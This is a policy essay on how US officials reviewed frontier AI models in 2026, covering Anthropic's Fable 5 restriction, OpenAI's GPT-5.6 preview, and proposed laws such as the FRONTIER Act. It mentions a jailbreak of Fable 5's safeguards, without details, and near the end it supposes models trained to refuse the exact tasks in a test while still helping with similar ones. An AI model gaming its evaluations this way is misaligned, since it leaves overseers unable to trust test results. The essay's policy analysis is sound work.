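About 20 companies got the GPT-5.6 preview at launch. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared names with the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI therefore had some influence over who got early access, but less than if it had chosen alone. A smaller developer whose model falls below the threshold can still choose its own early customers.

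The larger advantage probably goes to the customers who get access. Rothrock, whose company was not among the organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, calls the result a "two-tier market." He had no way to apply, and he does not know how officials chose the organizations or whether his competitors were among them.

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group for defensive cybersecurity, so officials could reasonably put a bank or a power company ahead of a maker of legal software. That reason is weaker for GPT-5.6, which a partner could presumably also use for ordinary work. If officials had cleared only one of two competing software companies, its 13-day lead would have needed another justification. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access before an election and refusing the other. There is no public sign of anything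 like that, but outsiders could not detect it while the names remain secret.

### Looking government-approved

The White House denies that it approved GPT-5.6, but customers may still think it did. Smaller and open-source labs worry that the framework will entrench closed models that look "government-approved," Nolan reports. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, suggests that early-access status could help a developer win government contracts and that being a trusted partner could also be commercially valuable. These predictions are reasonable, but neither article gives sales figures or an example of a customer who chose a model for this reason.

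Anthropic has already cited government testing in its favor. When it brought back Fable 5, it said Commerce Department researchers agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." But in the same announcement, Anthropic had to explain why the government had restricted the model, so official attention can damage a developer's reputation as well as improve it.

### Open models avoid the delay but also the approval

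The developer of an open model does not have to wait 30 days or hand over an unreleased product, which could help it catch up with the leaders. But it has no government review to show a cautious customer. A bank choosing between a reviewed closed model and an unreviewed open one may pick the closed model, even if the open one would have done just as well in the same tests. Nolan reports that companies working with open models are unsure whether they could submit one voluntarily. Allowing voluntary submission would remove much of the disadvantage, but a review before release would bring back the delay.

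The exemption for U.S. open models can help large companies as well as small ones. Nvidia, whose employees attended the August briefing, makes open models. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develop closed models, might also escape review because their models may not count as state-of-the-art, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The framework could therefore help some very large companies catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

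### Were Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 similarly situated?

Unequal treatment among the leading developers may matter more than any advantage they share over smaller ones. The government ordered Anthropic to restrict a model it had already launched, but only asked OpenAI to delay one. It cited security both times, so the two models were similarly situated if they posed about the same danger and officials had the same options for dealing with it.

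| What an outsider would need to know | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability without safeguards | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | Close to Mythos Preview, the April model, on one test, by OpenAI's account |
| Ways around the safeguards | One that Amazon researchers reported; its seriousness is in dispute | The government has cited none publicly |
| Results of the government's own tests | Only Anthropic's summary | Not public |
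| Availability when officials stepped in | On general sale for three days | Not yet released |
| Developer's response to a request | Refused to fix or withdraw it, by a Trump adviser's account | Agreed to a limited preview |
| Threshold that officials applied | Not public | Not public |

Public information is not enough to establish whether the models were equally dangerous. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company's model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. Without the same tests on both models under the same conditions, this is little evidence of which would have helped an attacker more. But the difference in timing could justify different methods, since a request to delay a launch is useless once the model is on sale.

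GPT-5.5 is a more awkward comparison for the government because it was on sale at the same time as Fable 5. Anthropic tested the Amazon researchers' findings on other models and reported that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model, could find the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. The government left all of these models on the market.

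Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that one official said other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This could justify treating Fable 5 differently even if Anthropic's tests were accurate, because a flaw in its safeguards could expose much greater abilities than GPT-5.5 had. Anthropic says the bypass did not reach those abilities, and the government has published no evidence that it did.

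### Retaliation or security?

Some critics suspect the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of Claude. Anthropic was contesting the department's "supply-chain risk" label in court at the time. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's record of targeting its enemies leaves little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. But the Center concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

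The strength of the response adds to the suspicion. The Decoder reported that Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, called the response wildly disproportionate. It also reported that the White House wanted to send a message.

Giving the administration's account, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic dismissed the bypass as not serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic says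 the government gave it only verbal evidence and that the order did not explain the concern in detail.

Later events fit the security explanation reasonably well. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government then lifted the controls. Officials also made a request to OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Defense Department. But that request came two weeks later and was much milder, so it does not rule out retaliation against Anthropic. Officials may have had a real security concern and also responded more harshly because they disliked the company.

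Anthropic's refusal could justify giving it an order when OpenAI received only a request, since an agency that believes a product is dangerous cannot just accept that answer. The order is fair only if officials would have made the same demand of any developer whose model had a similar flaw. Otherwise, they were punishing Anthropic for disagreeing with them. RUSI notes that without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate alone, and that a company the government has just called a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse.

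### What carries over from finance and medicine

Much of the new investment in firms in Britain's fintech sandbox arrived before investors knew how the tests had gone, so it is plausible that admission itself served as a certification. But the effect was strongest for young firms that investors knew little about. Customers already know OpenAI and Google, so official approval would probably help those companies less than it would help an unknown developer. Unknown developers are also the least likely to have seen the framework.

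The first company to go through a review may also wait longer than those that follow. Among medical devices, the first of a new type waited 34% longer for approval than the next. Anthropic was the first developer to face a government restriction of this kind, and it waited five days longer than OpenAI. Two cases with different causes can't establish a pattern, but the next developer could avoid some of Anthropic's trouble by studying what satisfied officials.

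How much a rival can learn from another developer's review depends on what becomes public. Later medical devices got through FDA review faster after the agency published guidance, and SEC letters help other firms because they are public. The government has published no comparable reasoning about frontier models. Most of what a rival can learn from the Fable 5 case comes from Anthropic, which described the bypass, its new filter and its commitments. If a developer kept such details private, its rivals would learn almost nothing.

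The comparison with finance and medicine has limits because a frontier review restrains a developer, while a sandbox or a no-action letter relieves a firm from a rule. Firms left out of that relief have reason to complain, but in a frontier review the company with reason to complain may be the one that officials choose to review. A developer that must wait 30 days while a rival freely launches an equally dangerous model has been treated unequally, even though no one received an exemption.

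There are also too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison to be of much use. The British studies had 46 to 56 sandbox firms and still produced imprecise estimates. With three or four companies and a handful of reviews a year, anyone checking for favoritism would have to examine each decision in detail.

The possible harm is also much greater. A lender can usually compensate a borrower it has treated unfairly, but nobody could fully undo an attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid. The risk of such an attack gives officials a reason to act on weaker evidence than a financial regulator would need. It also makes bad decisions easier to excuse, because almost any restriction sounds prudent when the danger is large and the evidence is secret.

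Finally, a model that is state-of-the-art in June may be ordinary by December, so a second developer could release an equally capable model then without a review. That would be fair if attackers could already get the same help from the first model. It would be harder to defend if the first model had strong safeguards and the second had weak ones, because the second release would then give attackers help they couldn't get from the first.

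### The case for reviewing only a few developers

The government has a good reason to focus on the largest developers if their models pose most of the risk. Ramkumar writes that the framework is most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three can afford the security and staff that a review requires. Reviewing every start-up in the same way would take up officials' time with models that add little danger, and could cost a small company a month of sales it cannot spare. Critics who worry about entrenching the largest developers should count it as a benefit that the narrow scope spares small companies this burden.

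The exemption for open models weakens this defense somewhat. Nolan notes that Washington worries about open Chinese models that come close to the American frontier, but the framework does not cover them. Their developers probably would not volunteer for review anyway.

The framework's narrow scope also does not justify withholding it from companies it does not yet cover. A start-up a year from the frontier needs to know what a review will involve before it decides how to train, secure and finance its next model.

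## How could frontier-model reviews be made consistent and open to audit?

It is hard to check whether the US government treats AI developers alike because the framework and the tests are secret and there are very few developers to compare. An inspector with a security clearance could review the secret material, but the small number of developers would limit statistical comparison even if every file were public.

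### Why statistics can't settle the question

Suppose six developers submit models for review, and officials clear only the three that are on good terms with the administration. Choosing three developers at random would produce this damning-looking result 5% of the time, because there are 20 ways to choose three out of six.

That is borderline evidence by the usual statistical standard, even though it is the most lopsided result possible. Clearing two friendly developers and one unfriendly one would be almost no evidence of favoritism, because a random draw favors the friendly side at least that much half the time.

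Critics also tend to decide who counts as friendly after they see the results. They could sort developers by campaign donations, military contracts or former officials on staff, among other things. Five unrelated ways of splitting the six developers into two groups of three would give about a 23% chance that at least one friendly group matches a random result perfectly.

A result that looks innocent does not rule out favoritism either. If all six models were equally safe but officials cleared friendly developers 90% of the time and others only 50% of the time, this severe bias would produce the perfect split in only about 9% of cases.

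Waiting for more reviews is of limited help, since most would involve the same three or four companies. Officials who find a weak safeguard in one company's model have good reason to look harder at that company's next model.

Written reasons can be more useful, because an official who holds back a model in June has to explain why before knowing which model will arrive in September. If the official's reasons were that the June model could break into hospital networks and that users could easily get around its safeguards, an inspector can check whether the September model had the same two faults. If the files record the bar that Mythos set and GPT-5.5's score, an inspector could also quickly check the official explanation for leaving GPT-5.5 on sale during the Fable 5 shutdown.

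Small numbers also make it possible to read everything. A dozen reviews produce only 66 pairs, so one person could compare them all.

### Designing a secret review that someone can check

The government could publish which models it covers, what developers must submit, who decides and what the possible outcomes are. The test questions and exact thresholds could go in a classified annex. Having these rules in writing would expose an official who invented a new requirement for an unpopular developer. A company without cleared staff couldn't read the annex, so the government would need to clear at least one employee at any company approaching the threshold.

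Every model should also go through the same tests under the same conditions. A model that finds a particular software flaw in 20% of attempts will find it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. Two identical models will therefore look very different if testers give one a single attempt and the other ten. Officials should run the same tests on models already on sale to see whether a restricted model is more dangerous than those. But common tests can still disadvantage a developer whose model works poorly with the testers' software.

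A second team could then score the same model without knowing the first team's results. Hiding the developer's identity is harder, because a model's style often reveals it. If both teams score the same 200 answers, an inspector gets 200 comparisons from a single review. The two teams could still share a bias, so the inspector could also give reviewers invented case files and vary the developer's name at random, which would test directly for bias toward a name.

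A time limit for every review would stop officials from leaving one developer waiting indefinitely. The rules would have to define a complete submission, or officials could delay the start by asking for more documents. They would also have to specify what happens when time runs out. Automatic release could put a dangerous model on sale just because testers were short of staff, so requiring a senior official to sign a written extension would be safer. Officials could still answer a favored developer on day 10 and its rival on day 30, so the inspector should compare dates as well as decisions.

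Written reasons let a developer correct errors and fix its model. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, policy analysts who criticized the Fable 5 order, warned that unexplained use of export controls "will make companies slow-walk new models," according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. But a developer can't see the reasons other developers got, so it can't tell whether officials treated it worse than its rivals.

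Only an inspector with access to all the files can make that comparison. The files must cover models that officials examined and left alone, since officials may favor a company by never asking it for anything. Access would be complicated because the reviews involve several departments, each with its own inspector general, and White House offices that have none. GAO works across agencies and might be a better choice than any one inspector general.

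### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a bill in July 2026 that includes several of these ideas. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer could work out for itself which duties it had:

| Category | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's risks by the time it is released; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
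| Large | At least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years | Also publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | At least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

Officials would have little room to interpret these thresholds for or against anyone, whereas the current framework leaves "state-of-the-art" undefined. An inspector would also have similar reports from every developer in a category.

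A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules after public notice and comment. A start-up that wasn't invited to the White House briefing in August could read the draft rules and object to them.

The verifiers are a weaker point. Each would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, but would propose its own tests when applying for a license and would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two verifiers could easily reach different answers about the same model, and developers would choose which one to hire. The under secretary could reduce the differences by setting minimum requirements, and could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, though the bill doesn't require the second team to work blind.

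The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without prior approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of certain kinds of incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Before a provisional order became final, the developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order and share the information behind it. For a final order, the secretary would have to give written facts and reasons and state the conditions for lifting it. The order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would publish it with sensitive details removed and send Congress a copy, with a classified annex if necessary.

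These protections are much weaker for the provisional order that comes first. It could last up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgment, and no court could review it in that time except on constitutional grounds. The secretary would have to give the developer and Congress the preliminary basis for the order but would not have to publish it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar episode could begin and end under a provisional order, and the public would see at most the notice lifting that order.

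The bill also doesn't require the secretary to explain a decision not to act. If verifiers warned about two models and the secretary suspended only one, an inspector would find detailed reasons in one file and possibly none in the other. The bill would require GAO to report each year on the market for verifiers, but not on whether the secretary's orders were consistent.

Finally, the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent much of the improvisation of June 2026, but perhaps not all of it, because an official could give a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping advanced technology from foreign nationals.

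### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic proposed letting a judge decide whether to block a model, in a draft bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

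A court can help make decisions consistent because both sides present evidence, the judge gives reasons, and the next developer can cite the ruling. But a judge sees only the cases Commerce brings. If Commerce sued one developer and ignored a rival with an equally dangerous model, the judge might never hear about the rival. If the standard of proof is very high, there may also be too few cases to set useful precedents.

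Critics mainly objected that the draft would make dangerous models too hard to stop. According to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue later, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

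Mowshowitz is probably right about true emergencies, but taking a model down first gives its rivals time to win its customers before anyone has checked the government's reasons. The FRONTIER Act's expiring orders are a reasonable compromise, though 45 days is a long time to go without court review.

The draft's rules for evaluators would worsen the problem of developers choosing lenient verifiers. Evaluators would have to register with Commerce but could certify themselves, and Commerce could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Two equally risky models could then get different reports because one developer had chosen a more lenient evaluator.

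Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model should be "guarded against abuse," but that the bar shouldn't be so high that the government never uses the power. He also said the draft would not replace export controls. If so, the government could restrict a model as it did Fable 5 and avoid the court. But Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model.

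Anthropic has since distanced itself from parts of the text. Chief executive Dario Amodei said on December 7 that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he also conceded that the text's clause overriding state laws was too broad and said Anthropic would support mandatory testing and evaluators with the same kind of access as employees.

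### Laws that set common duties

California and the European Union don't approve models one at a time, which avoids much of the problem because officials can't clear one company's model sooner than another's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

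However, equal duties under SB 53 don't guarantee equal caution, because each developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. One company might delay a model that can help an amateur make a weapon, while another sets a higher threshold and releases a similar model. Both would comply with the law if they followed their own frameworks. The state can still treat companies unequally when it decides whose violations to pursue.

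The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, which leaves more to the Commission's judgment.

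The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Each decision would concern one company and would need the same records as an American review. But these decisions should be less common than American reviews, because the Commission would have to act only when something seemed wrong.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Congress had not passed any of the American bills by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and that Obernolte was not formally backing the new version. Two stronger proposals had also appeared: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan House draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would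 have overridden state rules like SB 53.

| Measure | Who tests the models | Is approval needed before release? | Who can stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | No | Commerce Department | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Yes | Commerce Department | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
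| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | No | A federal court | Under revision |
| SB 53 | Mainly developers | No | Nobody, under this law | In force |
| EU AI Act | Mainly developers | No | European Commission | In force |

The SAFE AI Act would make it easiest to give every model the same tests, because the government would do the testing. Evaluators who spend years inside one company might come to share its view of its products, so the government would need to rotate them among companies. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. MONITOR would do the most to formalize the present process, so it would have the greatest need for consistent files.

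Like the SANDBOX Act, these bills will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House is moving faster and has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If the auditors use different methods, an inspector will have trouble comparing their findings.

### Would fixed criteria go out of date?

Fixed criteria can become outdated quickly in this field. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing, so the law could eventually fail to cover a dangerous model. Developers can also game criteria they know in detail, for instance by training a model to refuse the exact tasks in a test but still help with similar ones.

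Revising the criteria regularly and using secret test questions that change over time would help with both problems. Officials would still need some discretion, because a new model may be dangerous in a way nobody has listed. The published criteria would produce a default decision, and any official who departed from it would have to sign a note describing the danger and the evidence for it.

For example, a model might score below the hacking threshold but be unusually good at designing pathogens. If officials held it back for that reason, they would have to test later models for the same ability or explain why they hadn't. If officials departed from the criteria in three of 20 reviews, an inspector could study those three closely, but 12 departures would mean the criteria needed rewriting.

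A determined official could still write a plausible note for a favored company, as Epstein would expect. But each note would limit what the same official could say about the next model. When reviews are secret, this works only if someone outside the process compares the notes. The inspector should therefore report to Congress as well as to the officials in charge. Otherwise, those officials could ignore an unwelcome comparison without anyone knowing.
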